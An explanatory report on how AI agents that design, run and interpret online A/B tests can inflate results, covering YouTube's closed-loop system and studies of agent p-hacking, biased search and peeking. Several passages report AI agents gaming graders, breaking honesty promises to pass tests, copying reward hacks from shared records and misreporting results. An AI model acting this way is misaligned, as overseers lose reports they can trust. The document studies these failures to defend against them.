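# Integrity risks when AI agents design, run and interpret their own controlled experiments

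## How online experiments work and what is now handed to AI agents

An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, tests two versions of a website, app or recommendation system on live users. Software randomly assigns each user to a changed version (the treatment) or the current one (the control), and the company compares how the two groups behave. Companies use these experiments to decide on page designs, prices, search rankings and the models used to recommend videos. Microsoft runs about 100,000 of them a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

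People used to make nearly all the judgments in online experiments. Several large companies now hand some or most of them to experimentation agents, which are AI systems that propose, launch, stop, analyse or act on controlled experiments. Online experiments can mislead in well-known ways even when everyone is careful and honest. An agent could repeat those errors faster or exploit them. How easily it could do so depends on how an experiment works and which decisions people still make.

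### One experiment in numbers

Suppose 10% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the shop wants to know whether a shorter checkout page would raise that share. If it launches the new page and compares this month with last month, the season and the advertising will have changed too. If it lets visitors choose a page, those who choose the new one may be keener buyers to begin with. Random assignment removes both problems. The software typically feeds each user's identifier and a random seed into a hash function and uses the output to assign the user to a group, regardless of who they are. With 100,000 users in each group, the two groups closely resemble each other in age, income, intent and everything else that nobody measured, so the page is the only systematic difference between them.

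No user sees both versions at the same time, so the shop cannot learn how the new page affected any one person. It can estimate the average effect by taking the difference between the two groups' averages. If 10,000 control users (10.0%) and 10,300 treatment users (10.3%) buy, the estimated average effect is 0.3 percentage points, a 3% lift over the baseline. This average can hide a gain for some users and a loss for others.

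Two groups of this size would differ a little by chance even if the pages worked equally well. To estimate how much, we count each user as 1 (bought) or 0 (did not buy). At a purchase rate of 10%, the standard deviation of these values is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Dividing this by the square root of the number of users gives the standard error of a group's average, which measures how much the average typically differs from the true value by chance. Here it is 0.3 / √100,000, or about 0.095 percentage points. Both groups have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 0.134 points.

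The 95% confidence interval is the estimated difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here from about 0.04 to 0.56 points. Over the long run, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect. The interval in the example barely excludes zero, and it is compatible with a lift of less than half a percent as well as one of more than 5%.

The same evidence can be expressed as a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect and the test's other assumptions held. In the example, it is about 0.026. People often misread it as the probability that the result is a fluke. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found this misreading in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of Optimizely, which sells testing software. The probability that a declared winner is false is a separate quantity,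 called the false positive risk, which also depends on how often the changes a company tests work.

Before the experiment, the company sets a significance level, by convention 5%, and declares an effect only if the p-value falls below it. With 100,000 users per group, the difference must exceed 1.96 × 0.134, or 0.263 percentage points, which is about 2.6% of the 10% baseline. The significance level is also the test's false positive rate. Among experiments on changes that do nothing, 5% will still reach significance, half as apparent gains and half as apparent losses. This rate applies only when the company checks one planned metric once, at a planned time.

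Power is the probability that the experiment detects an effect of a given size that really exists. If the new page truly raised purchases by 2.6%, the estimate would fall above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For the conventional 80%, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, 2.8 in all. Some algebra turns this into the rule of thumb that Kohavi and colleagues give for the number of users in each group:

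n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the company wants to detect. (The 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up.) The shop's experiment has 80% power only for lifts of about 3.8% or more. For a true lift of 1%, it has roughly an 11% chance of showing a significant gain. The shop would need 1.44 million users per group to raise that chance to 80%.

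Such small effects are normal. The power-analysis paper reports from experience that lifts are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. One of its experiments resembles the worked example but has almost ten times as many users. It compared square and rounded add-to-cart buttons at Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain, for 16 weeks, with about 977,000 users per version. The share of users who clicked was 10.07% with square buttons and 10.14% with rounded ones, a lift of 0.73% that was not significant (p = 0.09). An earlier published study of the same idea, with 919 visits in total, had reported a lift of 55%. At ordinary sample sizes, most real improvements are therefore hard to tell from noise, and whoever chooses the metric, the stopping time and the analysis has many chances to report noise as an improvement.

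### The steps of an experiment and who decided them

Experienced analysts traditionally watched each experiment closely from beginning to end, according to *Three Key Checklists and Remedies for Trustworthy Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019). Its checklists draw on practice at eight companies, including Microsoft, Airbnb, Netflix and Booking.com, and The Morning Paper's summary of the same title (2019) presents them in order. With some detail from Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, the checklists show what a person decided at each of eight steps.

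1. The idea. Someone on the product team proposed a change and gave a reason, from data or from talking to users, to expect a particular effect.
2. The metric. The team chose the primary metric, on which the decision would rest, and wrote down which way it should move. It added guardrail metrics, which must not get worse, and checks on data quality. Microsoft's advice is to drop any hypothesis that the chosen metrics could not refute, such as a claim to "improve branding" with no measure of the brand.
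3. The assignment. An engineer decided what to randomise (browser cookies, user accounts, whole companies) and how much traffic to risk. Cookies are simple but unstable, because a user who clears them may land in the other group on the next visit. Teams often started at 1% of traffic and raised the share in stages.
4. The duration. An analyst worked it out in advance from the smallest effect worth detecting and the expected traffic. Most experiments at 13 organisations lasted two weeks or less, according to 2019 figures cited in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), though some platforms run tests of three months or more.
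5. Stopping. People monitored the running test and shut it down if harm passed a limit that they had set beforehand. Ending a test early for good news was another matter, and Fabijan and colleagues recommend leaving that to the rules of the platform and not to the experimenter.
6. The analysis. The analyst confirmed that enough users had taken part and that the data were sound, looked for outliers and for effects that were wearing off, and compared groups of users.
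7. The decision. A team or manager launched the change, dropped it or ran it again. The estimated effect was one input among several, since costs and benefits that no metric captures also counted.
8. The lesson. Someone recorded what the team had learned, and the record fed the next round of ideas.

Fabijan and colleagues found that most of the analysis takes place before an experiment starts. The first four steps happen before any outcome exists, so nobody can adjust them to fit it. This protection weakens when experiments follow each other quickly on the same product, because whoever picks the metric and duration of the next experiment already knows the results of the last. People have always been tempted to let those results shape their choices, and an agent that runs every step makes such choices every day with the whole record of past results in its input.

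### Degrees of delegation

In the lightest form of delegation, an agent fetches results and explains them. Meta's ABTest Agent does this. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) stress that it leaves the launch decision with the experimenters. Errors by such an agent can still lead to a bad decision, but only if a person believes them.

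A company can go further and let an agent propose and prepare tests, with a person's approval before any user sees the change. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Google Discover, Google's personalised content feed. It has five agents: one suggests new settings for the ranking system, another criticises the suggestions, a third writes the code, sets the share of traffic, the control group and the duration, and schedules the test, and the other two turn the results into guidance for later rounds. The paper describes the workflow as needing no human effort, but the engineers who use the system must review each test before it starts. The timing of this review is useful because neither the engineers nor the agents have seen any results from the test yet.

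In a closed loop, the agent reads the result of one experiment and sets up the next without waiting for a person. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has built for its shopping recommendations. *AgentX* (2026) describes another, in which agents give each test a verdict of keep, extend or discard and pass guardrail breaches to people.

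### A closed loop at YouTube

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete account of a closed loop that Google runs on YouTube, written by its builders. They used Google's Gemini language models to improve the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page, and later applied the same design to another part of the site.

The ranking model learns from logs to predict a reward, a score that combines signals such as watch time. The reward stands in for long-term user satisfaction, which YouTube can observe only after days or weeks, through live business measurements that the paper calls north star metrics. A model can get better at predicting the reward while serving users worse. So the engineers use ordinary training to fit the model to a given reward, and have agents search for the optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the model),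 neural network architecture and reward definition that do best on the north star metrics.

The two agents share an Experiment Journal, a stored history of every configuration tried so far, with its offline score on logged data and, if it went live, its online results. Both agents' prompts include the journal, sorted with the best offline scores first. The agents depend on it heavily. Wang and colleagues tested this on the search for a better optimiser, in six runs of 70 ideas for each variant of the prompt. Proposals made with the full history had an average normalised loss of −0.84 (lower is better), compared with 1.05 without any history, which was worse than every other variant. The intervals around most of the other variants overlap, so the evidence for finer comparisons, such as whether it helps to call the model an expert in the prompt, is weak.

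The Offline Agent supplies candidates. It starts a new run each day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, schedule training jobs or score finished models. Each proposal contains an explanation and a "delta", a small edit to the current production configuration. The prompt requires a set number of proposals under each of three headings (exploration, exploitation and innovation). Without that requirement, the agent drifted into trivial adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11.

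The Offline Agent divides its components among three personas, each a separate prompt with its own tools and its own part of the code. A single prompt covering the whole codebase led to hallucinations once it reached about 400,000 tokens (fragments of words). The Optimizer and Architecture personas train candidate models and compare their loss, the error in predicting the reward. Because the reward stays the same, a lower loss means a better prediction of it.

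The Reward persona rewrites what the model is trained to achieve. Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". It first queries user logs to find patterns. In one example from the paper, it supports the hypothesis that shared videos yield more watch time by comparing average watch times for videos that users did and did not share. It then edits the reward formula and trains a model on the new version. Loss can't be used to compare these models, because a reward that is easy to predict produces a low loss even if it is a poor reward. The persona instead uses substitute scores, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches. In one case that went to launch, it multiplied the old formula by a new factor that signals whether the user is actively engaging with content.

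That phrase overstates things a little, since the agent cannot change the north star metrics and every new reward must still be tested against them. But the agent develops new rewards using substitute scores for engagement and comparisons of logged behaviour without random assignment. A link between sharing a video and finishing it, for example, may only mean that people share videos they would have finished anyway. The live experiment, which the second agent manages, is therefore important because it is the first sound test of cause and effect.

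The Online Agent runs once a day, in five phases:

1. It ranks the candidates in the journal by expected online performance and selects the top K, a number that the engineers set.
2. It trains the newly selected configurations and checks that training has converged.
3. It assigns live traffic to the new models.
4. It fetches the online metrics and writes them into the journal.
5. It shuts down the experiments of candidates that have dropped out of the top K.

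The agent re-ranks the candidates every day, partly from the results so far, and a candidate stays live as long as it keeps its place in the ranking. A language model thus makes one repeated judgment that covers duration, stopping and analysis, which people used to handle as separate steps.

The limits on harm are also written as text. The Online Agent's prompt has a section headed "guardrails", which tells it to maintain system safety and gives an example that caps the rise in one metric at 1%. The Offline Agent's published task has no such section. An instruction in a prompt influences a language model's ranking but does not enforce a limit as a check in the experiment platform's code would. The engineers' two remaining steps are to present the initial research idea to the Offline Agent and, at the end, to review the metrics that the Online Agent has collected.

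The paper reports nine improvements, with 95% confidence intervals. A "surface" is a place on YouTube where recommendations appear. The last two rows come from the other part of the site.

| Change found by the agents | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: switch to RMSprop | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Optimiser: training 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
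| Optimiser: training 2 times faster again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Architecture: gated path | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Architecture: refined activation | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Reward: new combined formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Reward: tuned settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
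| Other surface, optimiser: switch to FTRL | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Other surface, architecture: wide and deep model | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

The effects are tiny compared with those in the checkout example, and the intervals are up to about a hundred times narrower, which requires enormous traffic. Eight of the nine changes show a significant gain on the surface where they ran, but only six do so for YouTube as a whole. The two speed-ups were meant to make training cheaper, so a flat result was good enough. The agents' improvements beat 64% of the launches human engineers made manually in the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level one. For the tuned reward settings, the agent found values for four parameters in two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months without finding any that improved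 both metrics.

All nine are successes selected from a far larger number of attempts. For the architecture alone, the agent explored hundreds of possibilities before it proposed the gated path. Each interval describes a single experiment and does not correct for this selection. The gain of 1.10% would still be distinguishable from zero after almost any correction, but a gain whose interval starts at 0.01% might not be.

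Wang and colleagues report that the system runs around 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers working by hand. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Engineering time per experiment reportedly fell from between one and ten hours to zero, even though engineers still do the final review. The simplest explanation is that they review only the few candidates that come up for launch. If so, the agent's ranking determines which results they see.

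## Inherited error, biased search and deliberate exploitation

People who review only the candidates an agent puts forward depend on its reports of how those candidates did. A report has integrity if its result is as strong a piece of evidence as it is presented to be. In the checkout example, "a 3% lift, p = 0.026" is as strong as stated only if the shop compared one planned metric at one planned time. If the agent had looked at ten metrics and reported only the best one, every number in the report could be correct, yet a useless page would get such a report far more than 2.6% of the time.

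A result can have integrity and still be wrong, since even honest tests produce some false gains. A web page may also increase purchases even though the report that got it launched exaggerated the evidence.

The definition leaves out motive because a false report misleads its reader equally whether the agent made a mistake or intended to deceive. Motive does matter when the company tries to prevent more false reports. Teaching an agent more statistics will help if it misunderstands a test, but could make things worse if it is looking for tests to misuse.

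### Three causes and how to tell them apart

An agent's report can lose its integrity through:

- Inherited error. The agent repeats a mistake that people commonly make, such as using a test whose assumptions the data violate. It would make the same mistake whichever way the result came out.
- Biased search. The agent's choices depend on the results it has seen and favour pleasing ones, although it does not set out to mislead anyone.
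- Deliberate exploitation. The agent has identified a flaw in how others measure or judge its work, and uses the flaw to score well.

To distinguish inherited error, biased search and deliberate exploitation, changing the agent's situation and watching what it does is more informative than asking it, because its account of its own reasons may be false. If we give it the same experiment with a different outcome and it makes the same questionable choice, the error is probably inherited. If the choice changes with the outcome, the search is biased or the agent is exploiting something. To separate those two, we can keep the data the same and change what the agent has learned about how its work is scored. An agent that exploits the scoring should change its behaviour to match.

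Both tests are practical, because anyone can reset an AI agent and run it again. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) rerun an agent on many subsamples of its data and count how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. On data about immigration and support for welfare, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its reported analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On another dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one specification throughout. An agent can therefore search in a biased way even while trying not to. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that once an agent inspects the data, tries some alternatives and revises its plan, its choice of test already depends on the data.

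### A hard case: the day with the logging fault

Suppose the shop's agent runs the checkout test for 14 days and finds no significant gain. It then searches the logs, discovers that the server lost some purchase records on day 9, drops that day and reports a significant gain from the remaining 13. The fault is real, and most analysts would agree that the day should be excluded, but the agent would never have searched the logs if the first result had shown a significant gain.

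Dropping day 9 may make the estimate more accurate, particularly if the fault affected one group more than the other. But the p-value becomes less reliable, because its calculation assumes one chance to find a gain and the agent had two. The size of this problem depends on how easily the agent can find faults. Suppose the page has no effect and the same number of new users arrive each day. If the logs contain a single fault, on a day unrelated to the outcome, the chance of reporting a false gain rises from 2.5% to only about 3.1%, because the 13-day and 14-day estimates share most of their data and usually lead to the same conclusion.

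Real logs are messier, and an agent that can search all of them in minutes may find a genuine irregularity in almost any day's data. If it can always justify dropping the day on which the new page did worst, the chance of a false gain rises to about 6%, even though the reason for each exclusion is true.

This is biased search, because the agent would have kept day 9 despite its fault if the first analysis had shown a clear gain. The agent may well have picked up the habit from people, who check unwelcome figures harder than welcome ones. But the habit is not an inherited error in the sense used here, because such errors do not depend on the outcome, and this one always pushes results in the same direction. It becomes deliberate exploitation if the agent searched the logs because it had worked out that the reviewer would accept a documented fault as a reason to drop an unwelcome day. The log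 entries and the final report could be identical in both cases, so no one could tell which it was from this experiment alone.

The shop can repair the result without settling that question. It can check all 14 days for faults without seeing the outcomes. It can also ask for both estimates, with a note that the agent found the fault only after a disappointing result. Such a report would have integrity even though the search for faults was lopsided.

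### Errors that need no pressure

Agents also make plain statistical mistakes when nobody wants a particular answer. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives an agent a scientific question and a dataset. The agent must choose a statistical test, run it, report the p-value and decide whether there is an effect. The researchers compare its answer with the one from a reference analysis checked by domain experts.

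In one task, the agent had to test whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of a sample that consists of cancer cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme points in the dataset but, as a hurried analyst might, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway. Those few points produced a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which uses only the order of the values and so gives extreme ones no extra weight, found no significant association.

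The benchmark's 222 hard tasks include several traps of this kind. One is clustered data, in which observations come in related groups. A similar problem arises online when a company assigns users at random but analyses page views as if each were independent. One busy user contributes many views, so the company underestimates the noise. This mistake produces both false gains and false losses, but it still inflates the company's reported results if the company launches only the changes that appear to help.

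Miao and colleagues trained a model, Fisher-R1, to do better. They generated 8,642 artificial tasks with known answers, had the model imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a score for each attempt. Nine tenths of the score depended on how close the model's p-value was to the correct one, and the rest on its conclusion. The 14-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-5.4, and its success rate was on average 21% higher in relative terms than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may make fewer such errors.

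These results suggest that inherited error is largely due to a lack of skill, and that training can reduce it. But the results also depend on the reward. Fisher-R1 earned as much for correctly reporting a large p-value as a small one, whereas an agent rewarded for lift would earn less for reporting the large one.

### The argument for inflated gains

The case for expecting trouble from experimentation agents rests on three premises:

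1. The agent has instructions to find positive results, or a reward for finding them.
2. It controls choices that change the measured effect of a treatment without changing the true effect.
3. Those choices cost little, and people seldom see them.

If all three hold, the gains that the agent reports will on average exceed the true ones. This conclusion does not require dishonesty. Suppose two analyses of the same test are both unbiased, both have standard error σ, and their errors have correlation ρ. An agent that always reports the more favourable of the two will overstate the effect by an average of

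σ√((1 − ρ) / π)

In the checkout example, σ is 0.134 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement is about 0.05 points. A true lift of 1% would be only 0.1 points, so a single choice between two respectable analyses can overstate a typical real improvement by about half. Choosing among more analyses increases the overstatement. The argument depends on its premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

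### Whether agents favour positive results

One objection is that an agent has no clear reason to favour good news, because a company gains nothing from a false winner and developers train their models to be honest. Some evidence supports this. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which autonomous agents wrote and reviewed studies. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting a headline result.

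Coding agents also resist crude pressure to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant p-value. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026) tested two agents on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, varying both the framing of the research and the pressure to find something. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents kept their estimates stable even when the prompt asked outright for significant results, and refused such requests as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same kind of search as a way to describe uncertainty, they searched systematically through alternative analyses and reported inflated effects, most of all where the research design left many choices open.

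The agents had apparently learned to refuse requests that look like misconduct, which is a weaker safeguard than recognizing when a search will mislead. In a company, a request for a misleading search is likely to look legitimate. For example, a product manager who asks an agent to "look at whether it worked for anyone" usually means no harm.

Other experiments with coding agents had similar results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told Claude Code to select, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. Runs that ended in a verdict of "support" rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. The estimates changed much less than the verdicts, so a reader who checked the estimates might not have been misled. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes tasks in which the right answer was that the data or code needed to reproduce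 a finding were missing. Prompts that pushed for the published finding cut the share of correct answers on these tasks from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for OpenAI's Codex. Accuracy over all tasks did not fall, so an average would have hidden this decline.

Balani and Panda's own experiment complicates this account. They gave a model fixed summaries of four invented studies: one with a genuine effect, one in which a confound (response length) explained the apparent effect, one large enough to show convincingly that there was no effect, and one too small to tell. They used four prompts, asking for a neutral account, an honest one, a brutally critical one, and the strongest case that the findings mattered. They ran each combination of study and prompt 30 times, for 480 responses in all. A second language model, given the correct interpretations, judged whether each response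 got the substance wrong. The table shows the share that did.

| Study | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincing null | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Pressure clearly distorted the reports, but only 5 of the 480 responses made a result look better than the evidence allowed. When told to be brutal, the model dismissed a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look for significance in the study that was too small, it usually declined to claim an effect, but then went beyond the evidence by calling the result a credible null. The experiment measured how the model described results it was given, and did not let it choose an analysis. An agent that runs experiments also influences which results there are to report.

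Pressure can come from training as well as from prompts. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well with a grader, usually an automated one. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

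The models came from different stages of OpenAI's o3 reinforcement learning. A copy from an early stage broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. Further training therefore widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, it also made the models more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

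This is the best evidence for deliberate exploitation, because the researchers varied only what the model had learned about its judge, and the model's behavior changed accordingly. The evidence comes from versions of o3 without safety training, and the effect appeared more on some tasks than others. Højmark and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect remains in deployed models. An experimentation agent trained on the lifts it reports would still face a similar incentive, with the experiment platform as its grader.

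The incentive can also come from code outside the model that decides which results to keep. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up. Each has a component that scores finished experiments and picks the one to take further. Good practice is to choose a method by its scores on training and validation data and keep a separate test set for one final check. The researchers took five candidate experiments per project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. They changed nothing else and ran 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

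A component that used the test set as intended would have kept choosing the same candidate after the reversal. Instead, Agent Laboratory chose it in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 31.5%, down from 82%. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward.

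The systems' builders let the scoring component see the test results, which was enough to bias the search. YouTube's Online Agent has a similar structure, since live results influence which candidates it keeps. This bias remains even though the company wants true improvements, because the system can select only on measured improvements.

### Choices that move the measurement

An established experiment platform can take most of the dangerous choices away from an agent. Its code assigns the users, computes a fixed set of metrics and applies the same statistical test every time. An agent that can only submit a treatment and wait can't manipulate any of these steps.

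Where a company works this way, the objection holds, at least for a single experiment. Published systems let agents make more of the decisions. Google Discover's agents choose the control group and duration, subject to the engineers' review, and YouTube's agents decide which experiments continue. Agents that analyse results may also choose how to treat outliers, missing records and groups of users.

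Such choices can affect a result even when they look proper. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). The second reported practically no change (p = 0.855).

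The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Converted to the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which just includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent got a null result partly because its analysis was less precise. In an A/B test, a similarly imprecise analysis could make a harmful side effect look like no effect.

Survey data leaves an analyst more freedom than a randomised experiment. The analyst must choose which differences between people to adjust for, and that choice can completely change the result. Random assignment makes the groups comparable from the start, so reasonable analyses of an A/B test usually give more similar results. The inflation that Asher and colleagues measured grew with the freedom in the research design, so agents should have less to exploit in each A/B test. However, the effects they look for are far smaller,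 so even a slight shift in the estimate may decide a launch.

An agent that is free to choose how it reports its results does not always choose what makes them look best. Luo and colleagues gave the two research systems a task with two equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the test data so that one measure would give a worse result than the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the measure listed first in the task description in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the worse result. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with measures of its own. The researchers found these choices arbitrary and saw no evidence of deliberate misuse.

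They did find that both systems sometimes tested a method on a small part of the dataset, or on data the system had generated itself, instead of the full dataset, and the finished paper did not always disclose this. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where random errors in the labels should have capped the score at 80% or 70%. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs for its substitutions is speed. If that was the whole reason, these were careless shortcuts, but a scoring component that favours high scores would make such shortcuts more likely to be kept.

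More recent systems also have integrity problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (December 2026) covers an assessment of 135 papers written by nine agents. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

### Cheap choices and who sees them

An agent can try 50 analyses while it waits for the next day's data. A person needed days and some determination to do the same, and Fa and Culjak argue that this effort used to limit how many plausible but empty findings anyone could produce.

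It is less certain that people see those choices. Human analysts rarely write down the analyses they abandoned, while an agent's commands and outputs can all go into a log that software can read. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models caught about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July one model caught 99% of the errors in papers that had only one.

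That progress has considerably weakened the premise for companies that keep and check full logs. It helps less with biased search, because the final report of a biased search may contain no error. "We excluded day 9 because of a logging fault" can be true and reasonable, even if the agent made the decision after seeing the results and would have kept day 9 had they been favorable. A checker therefore needs the history as well as the report. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for bad practice using only the finished papers, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. They used a 2025 model, and a newer one would presumably do better with the same records.

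A person who approves the agent's work may also see a choice without examining it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial with 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

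When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the experts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They were working on these decisions themselves and had ample opportunity to disagree. An engineer who reviews several finished candidates in an afternoon will probably look less closely. Requiring human approval therefore does not ensure that anyone has weighed the choices independently.

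### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experimentation agents often share a record of earlier work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when that record contains an example of cheating. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the test.

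When working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Among agents with an empty record, adding a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

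Agents probably treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changes their behaviour. They probably also copy the cheat because it shows a working method for a problem that has no honest solution, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

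In YouTube's system, the Experiment Journal is a record of this kind, and its best-scoring entries appear at the top of the agents' prompts. Later proposals could therefore build on a reward formula that scored well by exploiting a weakness in the substitute scores. Its rank would mark it as a success even without an "accepted" label. Deleting a bad result from a dashboard would not remove this influence unless someone also removed the result from the journal or added a warning. In Vaid's experiments, a cheat by one team member led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record.

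How long the influence lasts depends on what the next agent receives. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate without exposure. Starting each experiment with a fresh agent and a short summary may therefore be safer than passing on the full history, although the full history improved proposals at YouTube.

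### How much of this applies to live tests

Little of this evidence comes from live A/B tests. The YouTube results do, but we cannot tell from them how much selection inflated the gains. At Meta, Daley and colleagues found that the company's ABTest Agent received requests for p-hacking, which is evidence of temptation in a real company, though mostly among the people rather than in the agent. The studies by Asher, Gunsilius, Fa and Herdağdelen and their colleagues used existing datasets, and Balani and Panda used invented summaries. Luo and colleagues studied machine learning research, while Højmark and Vaid mainly used programming tasks. P-Bench includes data from randomised experiments, but none from a test that an agent ran on users.

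Some of the findings should generalise better than others. Choosing the more favourable analysis has the same statistical effect on any data, and a selection rule that favours high measured results will inflate them in a live system as surely as in Luo's. How often an agent makes a given error or yields to a given prompt should generalise much less well, because it differs between models tested on the same task and may change with the next release.

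Live testing also differs from most of these studies in that the agent can influence which data are collected. An analyst with a finished survey can only choose how to interpret it, whereas an experimentation agent can look at the results so far and then decide whether to extend the test, end it, or start another with a slightly different treatment.

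## Peeking: stopping when the result looks good

Peeking is the simplest way to misuse that freedom. It means checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look significant, while using a statistical test that is valid for only one look. An agent can do this without choosing an unusual metric or excluding any data. Suppose the shop's agent stops the checkout test on day 4 because the new page is ahead with p = 0.017. The report is misleading because the agent would have continued the test if the page had been behind.

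### Why a test for one look fails under many

If the new page has no effect, the groups have a 5% chance of differing by more than 1.96 standard errors on any one day the shop picks in advance. But the difference fluctuates as users arrive, so a page with no effect may be well ahead in the first week and level by the end. Someone who stops at the first significant result would report that early lead as a finding. Their false positive rate is therefore the chance that the difference crosses the threshold at any of the times they check.

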